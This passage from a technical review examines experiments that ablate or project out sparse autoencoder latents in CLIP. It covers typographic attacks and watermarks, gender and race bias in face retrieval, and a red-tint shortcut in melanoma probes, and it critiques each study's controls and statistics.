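Joseph and colleagues tested whether switching off text latents protects CLIP from these attacks. They selected the latents by the same rule as for Waterbirds, but used ImageNet-100 pictures. A latent qualified if its average activation was at least 1 higher on pictures with an overlaid word than on the same pictures without one. On Waterbirds, duck latents could qualify because ducks often appear on water. Here the two sets of pictures differ only in the overlay, so a latent for cats or trucks can't qualify just because its object often appears with text.

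However, a threshold on the average favours latents that respond to writing in general over those that respond to particular words. Suppose a latent responds only to the written word "tiger", with activation 20, and "tiger" appears on one picture in 100. The overlay then raises the latent's average activation by only 0.2, well below the threshold.

Joseph and colleagues then added every latent whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with that of any latent already chosen. Random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value, so 0.2 is far above chance, but latents that pass this threshold can still have mostly different directions. The final set had 495 of the 49,152 latents.

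The second step, widening the set of latents, may matter more than it seems. Joseph and colleagues ablated the latents at the last layer, after which only normalisation and projection remain. A latent that is equally active for every written word therefore shifts the scores in the same way on every picture, and can't by itself favour "tiger" on one and "goose" on another. That requires latents for particular words or groups of words, which are more likely to enter the set through the widening. Joseph and colleagues don't report results without this step.

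The ablation raised accuracy on three collections of photographs in which someone has stuck a handwritten note on or near an object: from 66% to 72% on RTA-100, from 63% to 67% on PAINT, and from 54% to 79% on a set by Joanna Materzyńska and colleagues. It lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by 0.7 percentage points.

According to Hufe and colleagues, the three sets contain 1,000, 110 and 180 pictures, so the gains are about 60, 5 and 45 pictures. A gain of five pictures is too small to support much of a conclusion. The other two gains are solid, and they come from real notes even though the researchers chose the latents using computer-generated lettering. The small loss on ImageNet shows that the edit did little general damage, which partly compensates for the lack of a random-latent control in this experiment. Removing a random set of latents that are active on the same pictures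 would still be a useful test, because 495 latents is a large number to remove.

### Comparison with a learned prefix

Joseph and colleagues compared the ablation with Defense-Prefix, a method that Hiroki Azuma and Yusuke Matsui published in 2023. The method learns one extra token to put before each class name in the prompt and does not change the image encoder. It reached 73%, 66% and 83% on the three sets. The ablation was slightly worse on the first set and worse by about seven pictures on the third. It was better on the second by a single picture, and the paper's claim to have beaten the state of the art with the ablation alone depends on that result.

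The two methods change different encoders, so they can run together. The combination scored 73%, 67% and 88%, a real improvement only on the third set. This suggests that neither method alone removes the whole effect of the words there.

Defense-Prefix is at least as good a defence as the ablation, but it explains less. A better prompt doesn't show what in the image embedding pulled the prediction towards the written word, whereas the ablation narrows that down to 495 directions.

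### Ablating the heads that read

Dyslexify, a three-step method by Hufe and colleagues, intervenes earlier, on the attention heads that copy text from the patches to the class token.

1. They added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured, for each head, how much of the class token's attention to the patches fell on the text.
2. Starting with the highest-scoring head, they set its contribution to the class token to zero and kept it off if this improved accuracy on pictures with misleading words.
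3. They stopped when accuracy on clean pictures had fallen by a full point, or after ten heads in a row had brought no improvement.

This selected 8 of 144 heads in the base model and 29 of 288 in the large model. The table compares the results with those of the latent experiments, which used a base-sized model. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Test set | Latents ablated, base | Defense-Prefix, base | Heads ablated, large | Defense-Prefix, large |
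|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 66 → 72 | 66 → 73 | 54.4 → 71.0 | 54.4 → 62.2 |
| PAINT | 63 → 67 | 63 → 66 | 61.8 → 76.4 | 61.8 → 71.8 |
| Materzyńska and colleagues | 54 → 79 | 54 → 83 | 50.6 → 60.6 | 50.6 → 82.8 |

Ablating heads beat Defense-Prefix on two sets and lost badly on the third, so which method does better depends on the photographs. In Hufe and colleagues' own base-sized model, ablating heads did better on that third set, raising accuracy from 53.9% to 85.0%. On PAINT it raised accuracy from 58.2% to 72.7%. Both gains are larger than those from ablating latents, though the models were not the same, since their starting accuracies differ. Ablating heads probably helps more because the heads are a bottleneck. Switching them off keeps much of the text out of the class token, whereas an ablation at the last layer has to find every latent that encodes the text.

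In a second experiment, Hufe and colleagues left the selected heads on but fixed the share $\alpha$ of attention that the class token gives to itself in those heads, and scaled its attention to the patches to add up to $1-\alpha$. Raising $\alpha$ in steps made the attacks steadily less effective, and lowering it made them more effective. This strengthens the causal claim, because a graded response in both directions is harder to explain as general damage than a single on-off comparison.

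They also ran a benchmark in which a text detector found the words and blurred them before CLIP received the picture. Depending on the model, blurring recovered between 79% and 90% of the accuracy lost to the overlaid words, while ablating heads recovered between 60% and 73%. No internal edit could probably recover all of the rest, because the lettering hides part of the object. Blurring still did better on every model, so head ablation is more useful as evidence about CLIP than as a defence.

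As expected, the edit mainly reduced CLIP's ability to read. On a test of reading single words from a short list, the base model's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 pictures changed by less than a percentage point. Some reading ability remained, and the patch tokens keep their text information, so a larger system that uses those tokens may still be open to attack.

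Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, used sparse latents to find the attention heads that read text. They trained a sparse transcoder with a separate encoder for each head. In some heads, the pictures that most activated a latent looked alike, such as Siamese cats. In others, they shared only similar lettering, as with one latent for "Tamron" and "Tabor". Liu and colleagues then moved attention in the text-reading heads from the patches to the class token. This improved accuracy under typographic attack by up to 46.9% across five CLIP models and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most 1%. A gentler version acts only when a head's output is unusually large compared with its output on text-free pictures. Because the latents were used only to choose the heads, the result supports a causal role for the heads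 but not for any single latent.

### The watermark latent

There is much less evidence for watermarks. Dreyer and colleagues found a watermark latent (5581) in a large CLIP model. They chose it for its strong activation, along with latents for image captions (1149), car logos (9117) and electronics brands (4968), and report no measured effect on a prediction for any of the four.

No published study appears to have ablated this latent, or any other single watermark latent in CLIP, and reported the effect on its predictions. Three experiments come close.

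In their garbage truck test, Kauffmann and colleagues studied text on the pictures that is practically a watermark, since they describe it in one passage as a copyright tag. But they removed whole feature maps from an early layer, not a sparse autoencoder latent.

The heads in Dyslexify also respond to watermarks. In the base model, the head with the highest text score attended more to the patches when a picture had an overlaid word. On ordinary ImageNet-100 pictures its attention fell into two clusters, and Hufe and colleagues found incidental text such as watermarks and copyright tags in the higher one. Switching off this head and seven others raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 pictures by 0.64 points. Watermarks therefore can't have been helping much on average, but there are no separate figures for watermarked pictures, so gains and losses could be cancelling out.

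The third is a benchmark for removing concepts from image embeddings. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SwordBench*, include ImageNet-W, the watermarked version of ImageNet by Li and colleagues, among their tasks, and CLIP among their models. They find a direction $v$ of length 1 for the concept, in some cases by combining sparse latents, and remove everything in the embedding that lies along it:

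$$\bar h = h - (v \cdot h)\,v.$$

This is not the same as zeroing a latent, even if $v$ is that latent's direction $v_j$. Substituting $h = b + \sum_i a_i v_i + e$ gives

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i) + v_j \cdot (b + e).$$

Zero-ablation subtracts only the first term. The projection also subtracts what other latents, the constant and the reconstruction error contribute along that direction, so it changes the embeddings of pictures on which the watermark latent is inactive. But it can also remove watermark information that the autoencoder left in the error. Zaigrajew and colleagues measure the side effects as "collateral damage", the change in a classifier's performance on pictures without the concept. A linear support vector machine gave the directions that best separated pictures with and without a concept, but removing them still caused some damage, often more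 than removing directions built from sparse latents. Their classifiers are small neural networks trained on the embeddings, so the benchmark doesn't test zero-shot predictions.

### Why words give clearer results

A latent at the last layer affects the prediction only if it adds more to one class's score than to another's, and written words easily do this. CLIP learned from pictures with captions, and a caption often repeats words that are visible in the picture. A picture with "tiger" written on it therefore gets an embedding closer to the text embedding of "tiger". If the word adds 0.05 to the score for "tiger" and 0.01 to the score for "cat", the gap between them shifts by 0.04, which is often enough to change the prediction.

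A watermark doesn't name a class, so it can affect classification only if watermarks appear more often with some classes than others, either in the web images CLIP was trained on or in the data used to train a probe.

An experiment on chest X-rays illustrates this second route. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) compared networks fine-tuned on ordinary X-rays with networks fine-tuned on X-rays whose watermarks matched the diagnosis. Watermarks in the test images hardly affected the networks fine-tuned on ordinary X-rays. After fine-tuning on the watermarked X-rays, a conventionally trained network separated sick from healthy almost perfectly when the test watermarks matched the diagnosis (a score of 0.992, where 0.5 is guessing). When the watermarks were reversed, it rated the healthy X-ray as more likely to show disease in nearly every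 pair of one sick and one healthy X-ray (0.012). A network with CLIP-style pretraining also learned the shortcut but depended on it much less.

The failures that Dreyer and colleagues collected fit the same explanation. Zero-shot CLIP handled spurious correlations better than linear probes did, but handled text in the picture worse. Longer class descriptions and templates such as "an image of a ..." improved the separation of true class pictures from pictures with misleading text by 0.117, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. For spurious correlations, the change was −0.005, well within the margin of error. Dreyer and colleagues suspect that a longer prompt dilutes the match with a short word in the picture. That would not help with a watermark, which doesn't match the prompt's wording.

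Typographic test sets also make an effect easy to detect, because every picture has a misleading word and weakening the response to text is very likely to raise accuracy. Effects are harder to detect with watermarks, which are rare in most test sets and sometimes point to the right class.

### A test for the watermark latent

The missing experiment would combine the image edit with the ablation. Let $m$ be the margin for "carton", meaning its score minus the highest score of any other class. For each clean picture $x$ and its watermarked copy $x'$, a researcher would measure the effect of the watermark twice, first in unedited CLIP and then with the latent zeroed and the reconstruction error preserved:

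$$S = m(x') - m(x), \qquad S_0 = m_0(x') - m_0(x).$$

If $S$ and $S_0$ are averages over many pictures, $1 - S_0/S$ is the share of the watermark's effect that ablating the latent removes. For example, if the watermark raises the margin by 0.010 normally and by 0.004 after the ablation, that share is 60%.

The calculation makes sense only if $S$ is clearly above zero, which depends on the model. Li and colleagues found a much larger effect on cartons in a LAION-trained CLIP than in OpenAI's. Latent 5581 comes from a third model, trained on another web collection, DataComp-XL, and it is not known whether watermarks affect that model's predictions. It would be better to look for a watermark latent in the LAION model first.

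*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) notes that carton pictures in ImageNet often have Chinese characters in the middle and a web address or timestamp in the bottom right corner. These marks may activate different latents, so the researcher should add each mark to the pictures separately and ablate the latents both singly and together. The test should also include classes other than "carton", because Bykov and colleagues found that the characters affect many other classes in networks trained on ImageNet.

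If the ablation had no effect, it would be hard to tell whether CLIP ignores watermarks or the latent misses them. A planted watermark would help distinguish the two. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) studies a network that predicts "rook" whenever a certain watermark is present. Its method learned six directions without labels, and the area marked by one of them overlapped with the watermark's true area by 85% of their combined area. For CLIP, a researcher could train a linear probe on pictures where only one class has watermarks, then add watermarks to other pictures to confirm that the probe uses them. If zeroing the supposed watermark latent didn't change this probe's predictions, the latent would be missing most of the watermark information, and its lack of effect on zero-shot predictions would reveal little about whether CLIP ignores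 watermarks.

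## Gender, race and hair colour in face images

Joseph and colleagues also ran their ablation procedure on photographs of faces, with hair colour as the spurious feature. Three later studies switch off or weaken latents for gender, race or age. They mainly aim to stop CLIP from returning mostly men, or mostly people of one race, when someone searches for "a photo of a criminal". An edit that damages the embedding overall can also make search results more balanced, so these studies need good controls at least as much as the earlier ones did.

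### Two datasets and two tasks

*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014) introduced *CelebA*, a dataset of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes, including gender and blond hair. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) built *FairFace*, a dataset of 108,501 photographs from Flickr, because the faces in existing datasets were mostly white. They balanced it across seven race groups. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), crowd workers labelled race, gender and age, and the curators rechecked faces where a model trained on those labels disagreed with the workers. The FairFace labels therefore record how a person looks to strangers, and they allow only two genders.

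One task is attribute classification, where CLIP recognises gender or hair colour. The other is retrieval, where CLIP ranks all the pictures by similarity to a query such as "a photo of a criminal", and the researcher counts the men and women, or the members of each race group, among the top 500.

Gerych, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BendVLM*, set out the retrieval test that two of the three later studies follow. They compare each group's share of the results, $\hat p_g$, with its share of the whole collection, $p_g$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

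$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_g \hat p_g \ln\frac{\hat p_g}{p_g}.$$

They also report MaxSkew, which is the largest of the logarithms. For a collection with 40% men and 60% women, the measures work out as follows:

| Men and women in the top 500 | KL | MaxSkew |
|---|---|---|
| 200 and 300 | 0 | 0 |
| 250 and 250 | 0.020 | 0.223 |
| 350 and 150 | 0.184 | 0.560 |

A perfect score means that the results mirror the collection, so an even split scores slightly worse than 200 to 300 here.

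Neither measure depends on whether the pictures fit the query. Picking 500 pictures at random would give a KL of about 0.001 on average, so an edit that ruined the embeddings could look very fair. There is no correct face to retrieve for "criminal", so researchers have to check for damage on another task, such as recognising hair colour.

### Blond hair and gender classification

Joseph and colleagues had CLIP ViT-B/32 classify CelebA faces as male or female, using data in which blond hair is correlated with gender. They chose and ablated latents as they did for Waterbirds, with the same strict and relaxed rules. The counts in the table are inferred from their percentages.

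| Edit | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Correct out of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.78 | 140 |
| Latents, strict rule, layers 7 and 8 | 81.11 | 146 |
| Latents, relaxed rule, layer 9 | 86.67 | 156 |
| Ordinary neurons, relaxed rule, layer 1 | 80.56 | 145 |
| Random latents, best run | 78.89 | 142 |

Joseph and colleagues don't give the size of the worst group, but every worst-group figure in their tables is a multiple of 1/180 and every overall figure is a multiple of 1/720. This suggests that the test set has four groups of 180 images each. The worst group is presumably blond men.

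The strict gain is therefore six pictures. With 180 pictures, the standard error of the original accuracy is about three points, as large as the gain. The comparison is a little more precise than this suggests because it uses the same pictures before and after the edit. If the ablation corrected six predictions and spoiled none, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If it corrected ten and spoiled four, the figure would be 18%. The relaxed gain of 16 pictures is much harder to explain by chance, unless more than about 65 predictions in the group changed.

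The full tables are stronger evidence than the best result alone. Under the strict rule, worst-group accuracy rose in 40 of the 58 combinations of layer and autoencoder and fell in none. In layers 5 to 9, it rose with every autoencoder tested. The runs all use the same 180 pictures, so they are not independent, but their results are more consistent than those of the Waterbirds experiment. Worst-group accuracy did not change in any of the matching runs with random latents.

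The edit also did little harm to the other three groups. Unedited CLIP made 52 mistakes on the 720 pictures, 40 of them in the worst group. After the best relaxed ablation it made 38, 24 of them in the worst group, which means mistakes in the other three groups rose from 12 to 14. So the edit can't have worked by misclassifying large numbers of women as men.

It may still have shifted every score slightly towards "man", if few women were near the boundary. This is a real possibility because the selection rule could pick latents for make-up or long hair if most blond celebrities in the data are women, just as it could pick duck latents as water latents on Waterbirds.

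### Sixteen gender latents, ablated or projected out

Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, try to remove gender from the image embeddings of CLIP ViT-B/16. Their autoencoder has 16,384 latents, and they pick 16 of them in one of three ways:

- by the weights of a linear probe that predicts gender from the latents,
- by how closely each latent follows the picture's similarity to "a photo of a male" or "a photo of a female",
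- by Stylist, a method that measures how far a latent's distribution over pictures of men differs from its distribution over pictures of women.

All three use a latent's pre-activation, the number that the autoencoder computes before setting small values to zero.

They then compare several ways of removing the chosen latents. The conventional method, which they call masked reconstruction, subtracts the latents' contributions from the original embedding. Despite its name, this is a zero-ablation that keeps the reconstruction error, so losing that error can't explain any damage the method does.

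Their own method, Select-and-Project, uses the encoder directions. Each latent $j$ has a decoder direction $v_j$, which it adds to the reconstruction, and an encoder direction $E_j$, which the autoencoder multiplies with the embedding $x$ to get the pre-activation. A logistic regression that predicts gender from the 16 latents gives each one a weight $w_j$. The method combines their encoder directions into one, $q = \sum_j w_j E_j$, and projects it out of the embedding, as *SwordBench* does with its concept directions. It can instead project out the chosen directions without combining them. The table gives results on CelebA with latents chosen by Stylist. The last column is the chance that a picture with a given hair colour scores higher for that colour than a picture without it, in the group where CLIP does worst. Guessing gives 0.5.

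| What they removed | Gender skew (KL) | Hair colour, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| The 16 latents' contributions (ablation) | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| The directions $v_j$ | 0.067 | 0.652 |
| The directions $E_j$ | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| The combined direction $q$ | 0.079 | 0.752 |

Ablation roughly halves the skew but leaves CLIP's accuracy on hair colour close to chance. Bărbălau and colleagues suggest that edits like this do damage because the latents represent mixtures such as "human and male", so removing them also removes hair and other facial features.

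This can't be the whole explanation for ablation. Ablating the latents and projecting out their directions $v_j$ produce embeddings that differ only along those directions. The projection removes everything along them, while ablation leaves whatever the other latents and the reconstruction error contributed. The further drop from 0.652 to 0.528 must come from that remainder, which was probably harmless while the ablated latents balanced it.

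Projecting out the encoder directions reduces the skew more than ablation does. Bărbălau and colleagues report a skew of 0.035 on CelebA, compared with 0.061 after ablation (a 1.7-fold improvement), and 0.042 on FairFace, compared with 0.057 (a 1.3-fold improvement, with latents chosen by the linear probe). This is probably because projection makes $E_j \cdot x'$ zero for every edited embedding $x'$, so the latent's pre-activation is the same for men and women. After ablation, the pre-activation can still differ because other latents may contribute along $E_j$.

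The combined direction protects hair colour because it cancels what the latents' encoder directions have in common. Suppose one latent has encoder direction $s+g$ and another $s-g$, where $g$ separates men from women and $s$ is what their faces share. Projecting out both directions removes $s$ as well as $g$. With weights 1 and −1, the combined direction is $(s+g)-(s-g)=2g$, and projecting it out removes only $g$.

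However, the 1.7-fold improvement and the intact hair colour are in different rows of the table. The version that keeps hair colour has more gender skew than ablation. The abstract's larger figure, a 3.2-fold improvement over conventional use of autoencoders, comes from comparing the combined direction with an ablation of latents chosen by the linear probe. That ablation more than doubled the original skew, to 0.260 ± 0.154. Most of the 3.2-fold improvement therefore comes from the choice of latents.

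The comparison with an ordinary linear gender classifier, trained on the embeddings without an autoencoder, is a better argument for using latents. Projecting out the classifier's direction raised the skew to 0.146. The combined direction uses the same gender labels but has to be a mixture of 16 encoder directions. Bărbălau and colleagues think this restriction keeps it from including features that are merely correlated with gender in the data. A run with 16 random latents would have tested this, but they don't report one.

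On FairFace, the choice of latents mattered even more. For a collection that is half men and half women, the original KL of 0.130 corresponds to a gender split of about 75 to 25. Ablation reduced the split to 67 to 33, and projecting out the encoder directions reduced it to 64 to 36. When the latents were chosen by similarity to the text prompts, the same projection raised the KL to 0.346, or about 89 to 11. FairFace has no labels for hair colour or similar attributes, so there is no measure of what else these edits removed.

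### Editing the query

Retrieval compares a picture with a text, so a researcher can try to remove gender from either one. Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) edit the text in *SEM*. Their method, Sparse Embedding Modulation, uses an autoencoder with 16,384 latents, trained on the embeddings of 8.5 million captions.

For each latent $j$, they compute two scores between 0 and 1. The content score $C_j$ is the share of 328 neutral prompts on which the latent is less active than on the query. The bias score $B_j$ is high if the latent is unusually active on prompts about one group, such as "a portrait of a man", compared with both the neutral prompts and the prompts about other groups. The new activation is

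$$a_j' = M_j a_j + (1-M_j)\,m_j, \qquad M_j = (1 + C_j - B_j)^2,$$

where $m_j$ is the latent's median activation on the neutral prompts. With $C_j = 0.5$ and $B_j = 1$, a "man" latent keeps a quarter of its activation and gets three quarters of the neutral value. A latent with $C_j = 1$ and $B_j = 0$ has $M_j = 4$, so the method also strongly amplifies what is distinctive about the query. It then decodes the latents and discards the reconstruction error.

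Guimard and colleagues also tested a version that uses no prompts about gender or race. It takes the median activations over ten paraphrases of the query, and then weakens latents with a low content score. On FairFace with CLIP ViT-B/16, this version lowered the KL for race from 0.237 to 0.170 and for gender from 0.139 to 0.087. Their ablation study, which reran it with small differences in the numbers, separates the steps:

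| Version | Race, base model | Gender, base model | Race, large model | Gender, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited CLIP | 0.237 | 0.139 | 0.244 | 0.114 |
| Median of paraphrases, no autoencoder | 0.143 | 0.131 | 0.136 | 0.087 |
| Median of paraphrases in the autoencoder, nothing weakened | 0.139 | 0.078 | 0.124 | 0.093 |
| Full version | 0.170 | 0.088 | 0.147 | 0.123 |

Weakening the latents made all four figures worse. For race, nearly all of the improvement came from paraphrasing the query, which needs no autoencoder. For gender in the base model, the improvement came from passing the paraphrases through the autoencoder. Either of two steps may be responsible, though neither targets gender. One discards the reconstruction error, and the other takes the median across paraphrases, which sets to zero any latent that is active on fewer than half of them.

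The evidence from classification is better. CLIP has to recognise blond hair and gender is the spurious feature, the reverse of the experiment by Joseph and colleagues. The version with gender prompts raised worst-group accuracy from 61.2% to 70.9% in the base model and from 78.0% to 82.4% in the large one. In the base model, weakening the gender latents without amplifying any others raised it further, to 75.0%. Paraphrasing and decoding with nothing weakened gave 60.9%, so reconstruction is unlikely to explain the gains. A closer control would decode the single, unparaphrased query without changing any latent.

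### Gender, age and race latents against random ones

*Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, CVPR 2026) includes the control that the other two studies lack. Its method, DebiasLens, puts an autoencoder on the last layer of CLIP's image encoder, its text encoder or both. The researchers trained the image autoencoder on FairFace without using the labels.

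They do need labels to choose latents. A latent qualifies for a group, such as women, if it is active on at least a set share of that group's pictures (90% in their main setting) but falls short of that share in every other group. From the qualifying latents they take the one with the highest average activation in the group, set it to zero and decode. They then mix the result with the original embedding, giving the edited version a weight $\alpha$ of 0.6. In the notation of the earlier sections, zeroing latent $j$ produces

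$$h' = h - \alpha\,(a_j v_j + e),$$

so the edit removes 60% of the latent's contribution and also 60% of the reconstruction error.

An and colleagues measure skew as MaxSkew multiplied by 100, over the top 1,000 pictures. For queries with adjectives, editing the image side of CLIP ViT-B/16 lowered gender skew from 21.9 to 14.2, and editing the text side lowered it to 7.1. Editing both lowered it to 11.1, which is worse than editing the text alone.

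The next table compares the chosen latents with random ones in the image encoder, with $\alpha = 1$, which discards the reconstruction error completely.

| Skew measured | Random latents | Gender latents | Age latents | Race latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 10.6 | 10.5 | 9.2 | 11.3 |
| Age | 90.1 | 89.9 | 72.7 | 87.8 |
| Race | 57.6 | 56.8 | 63.0 | 43.5 |

Age and race latents clearly have effects of their own, since switching them off lowers the matching skew by 17.4 and 14.1 points more than switching off random latents does. Gender latents have no clear effect of their own. Gender skew was 18.8 without any edit, equivalent to about 60 to 40 in an evenly split collection. Switching off random latents lowers it to 10.6, about 56 to 44, and switching off gender latents lowers it by only 0.1 more. Nearly all of the reduction in gender skew must therefore come from replacing the embedding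 with its reconstruction. An and colleagues describe the gender latents as specific because switching them off had little effect on age or race skew, but it had little effect on gender skew either.

The same replacement lowered accuracy on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished object classes, from 99.5% to 59.1%. The autoencoder was trained only on faces, so it may well reconstruct objects badly. With $\alpha = 0.6$, accuracy was 97.5%, but skew was only 0.2 points lower with the gender latents than with the random ones.

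Age latents lowered gender skew more than gender latents did. An and colleagues found that 40% of the 25 age latents they examined responded mostly to one gender, and that men and women are unevenly distributed across FairFace's age groups. They report better separation in the text encoder, where gender latents affected gender skew but hardly affected age skew.

The edit also left most of the demographic information in place. The supplement to *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* reports that a classifier could predict gender with 95.9% accuracy from the original embeddings and 95.2% from the mixed ones. Its accuracy for race fell from 71.0% to 70.8%. An edit can therefore change which faces a search returns without removing much demographic information from the embeddings.

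### What a changed search result proves

If projecting out a direction makes search results more even, and projecting out random directions doesn't, then the direction carried demographic information that affected the search. But as with the watermark directions, projecting out a direction removes more than one latent's contribution, so the latent with that direction may not be responsible.

Suppose a "man" latent has direction $(1, 0)$, a "short hair" latent has direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the query "burglar" points along $(1, 0)$. On a picture of a short-haired man, the "man" latent has activation 1 and the "short hair" latent has activation 2. On a picture of a long-haired woman, both are zero. If we skip the division by length, the man's picture scores $1 + 2 \times 0.6 = 2.2$ and the woman's scores 0. Ablating the "man" latent leaves a gap of 1.2, but projecting out its direction closes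 the gap. A researcher who ran only the projection would attribute the whole gap to the "man" latent, although more than half came from hair. Pictures of short-haired women would reveal the mistake, because they score 1.2 both before and after the ablation.

Removing a gender direction can increase the skew. If hair and clothing give men an advantage of 0.3 in some search and the gender direction gives women an advantage of 0.2, projecting out the gender direction raises men's net advantage from 0.1 to 0.3. A similar effect may explain a result from Gerych and colleagues, who projected a gender direction out of stereotyped queries on FairFace. The KL divergence for gender fell from 0.094 to 0.033 in the large CLIP model but rose from 0.133 to 0.340 in the base model.

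For someone running an image search, it seems to me that it doesn't matter which latent was responsible if "criminal" no longer returns mostly men and the search still works for everything else. By that standard, BendVLM, a method by Gerych and colleagues that uses no autoencoder, is a strong alternative to editing latents. It projects gender out of the query and then adjusts the query until it is equally similar to reference pictures of men and of women. In the tests by Guimard and colleagues on FairFace, it reached a KL of 0.009 for gender in the base model, about a tenth of what Sparse Embedding Modulation achieved alone. Combining the two methods lowered the KL slightly further, to 0.007. BendVLM does need labelled reference pictures.

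Editing out one attribute can affect skew in another. When Gerych and colleagues projected gender out of queries about hair colour, racial skew in the results rose by about 36%. Similarly, when An and colleagues switched off age latents, more racial skew remained than when they switched off random latents. A search engine operator can catch such effects by measuring results for every group after the edit. An auditor who wants to explain why CLIP associates "criminal" with men also needs an error-preserving ablation, with matched random latents as the control.

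## Linear classifiers on CLIP embeddings: the melanoma case

A linear probe can depend heavily on a latent that zero-shot classification barely uses, because the two classifiers weight the same embedding differently. The direction of a red-tint latent is probably almost orthogonal to the difference between the text embeddings of "melanoma" and "harmless mole", unless captions often mention colour alongside one of them. But if the harmless moles in a training set are redder than the melanomas, training will usually turn the probe's weight vector $w$ towards the red-tint direction, because this lowers the training loss.

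Probes also tend to favour features that vary a lot, as Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. Logistic regression usually includes a penalty $\tau\|w\|^2$ on large weights. Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the embeddings along their $k$-th principal direction, and let $\beta_k = w_k\sqrt{\lambda_k}$ be the change in score from a step of one standard deviation. The penalty is then

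$$\tau\sum_k \frac{\beta_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

If tint has three times the standard deviation of lesion shape, a third of the weight gives it the same influence on the score, and the L2 penalty on that weight is a ninth as large. The probe may therefore rely more on tint even when shape predicts the label equally well.

Whitening removes this preference by rescaling the embeddings so that every direction has the same variance. On Waterbirds it raised a probe's worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points, without any labels for the background. The embeddings came from a ResNet-50 that Holstege and colleagues had fine-tuned on the same data, not from CLIP. On a text benchmark where negation words are the spurious feature, whitening made no significant difference. It helps only if the spurious feature varies a lot across the embeddings.

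### Frozen and retrained probes

After ablating a latent, a researcher can keep the old probe or train a new one, and the two tests can give opposite results. Suppose a probe has to tell melanomas from harmless moles, with equal numbers of each, and the embedding contains three centred values:

- shape, which is +1 or −1 and matches the label in 80% of the training pictures,
- a colour latent, which is +1 or −1 and matches the label in 95%,
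- a faint copy of the colour in the reconstruction error, which is +0.25 or −0.25.

If shape and colour mismatch the label independently, the least-squares probe with the smallest weights gives them 0.16, 0.77 and 0.19. The latent moves the score by 0.77, shape by 0.16 and the faint copy by only 0.05. Replacing the latent with its average, zero, gives these accuracies in per cent:

| Probe | Colour latent | Colour matches label as in training | Colour unrelated to label |
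|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Intact | 95 | 50 |
| Original, frozen | Ablated | 80 | 80 |
| Retrained | Ablated | 95 | 50 |

Ablating the latent improves the frozen probe's accuracy on the pictures where colour is unrelated to the label. The original probe therefore relied on the latent, and this reliance caused errors. The retrained probe makes the same errors because retraining raises the weight on the faint copy from 0.19 to 3.25. A researcher who ran only the retraining test could wrongly conclude that the original probe had never used the latent.

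Retraining instead tests whether a new probe can still learn the shortcut from the remaining embedding. The result also depends on the training method. A strong penalty on large weights might stop the new probe from using the faint copy, even though the information is still in the embedding.

### Red tint and melanoma

Dreyer and colleagues looked for a shortcut of this kind in skin-cancer detection. They used WhyLesion-CLIP, a CLIP model for skin lesions, and photographs from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). They trained a logistic regression on the embeddings of 3,629 melanomas and 4,000 other lesions from the 2019 collection, and trained an autoencoder on the 2019, 2020 and 2024 collections.

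Two of the most influential latents responded to a red or pink hue in the background. They contributed on average 4.9% and 2.8% of the probe's output, as measured by attribution. To test whether redness affected the diagnosis, Dreyer and colleagues doubled the red channel of the test pictures, capping each pixel at the maximum value.

| | Original pictures | Reddened pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on melanomas | 80.5% | 59.9% |
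| Accuracy on other lesions | 68.1% | 82.8% |

The share of missed melanomas roughly doubled, from 19.5% to 40.1%. The average of the two accuracies fell by only about three points, from 74.3% to 71.4%, so the edit mainly made the probe answer "not melanoma" more often. This is expected if the probe treats redness as a sign of a harmless lesion.

However, doubling the red channel brightens the whole picture, including the lesion, as well as tinting it. It also removes red-channel contrast between pixels whose red values were already above half the maximum. If dark or uneven pigment is real evidence of melanoma, the edit may have hidden some of it. Doubling the green or blue channel instead would show how much of the effect is specific to red.

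Dreyer and colleagues then trained a more robust probe. They took non-melanoma pictures on which one of the hue latents (2703) had an activation above 2.5, and others on which it was below 1.0. The difference between the average embeddings of the two sets gave a red direction $u$. Using only non-melanomas was sensible, because otherwise $u$ could have included the difference between melanomas and other lesions. During training they shifted each embedding $x$ by a random amount along this direction:

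$$x' = x + \alpha\,(p-0.5)\,u,$$

where $p$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and $\alpha = 0.5$. The largest shift is a quarter of the distance between the two averages.

To second order, these small shifts add a penalty proportional to $(w\cdot u)^2$ to the expected loss, which discourages the probe from relying on redness. Reddening the pictures lowered the new probe's melanoma accuracy by 5.1 points (standard error 2.0), compared with 20.6 points (2.1) for the original. Larger values of $\alpha$ made the probe even more robust.

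The pixel edits and retraining are good evidence that the first probe used redness and that another probe can depend on it much less. But Dreyer and colleagues never ablated either hue latent, so we don't know how much of the 20.6-point loss passes through them. The direction $u$ is also broader than one latent, because it contains everything else that differs on average between redder and less red pictures, perhaps including the camera or the patient's skin tone.

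The missing test is to redden the pictures while holding both hue latents at their values from before the edit, using the original probe and preserving the reconstruction error. If melanoma accuracy returned to about 80%, the latents would account for most of the drop in accuracy. Their small average attributions don't rule this out, since reddening may raise their activations far above normal.

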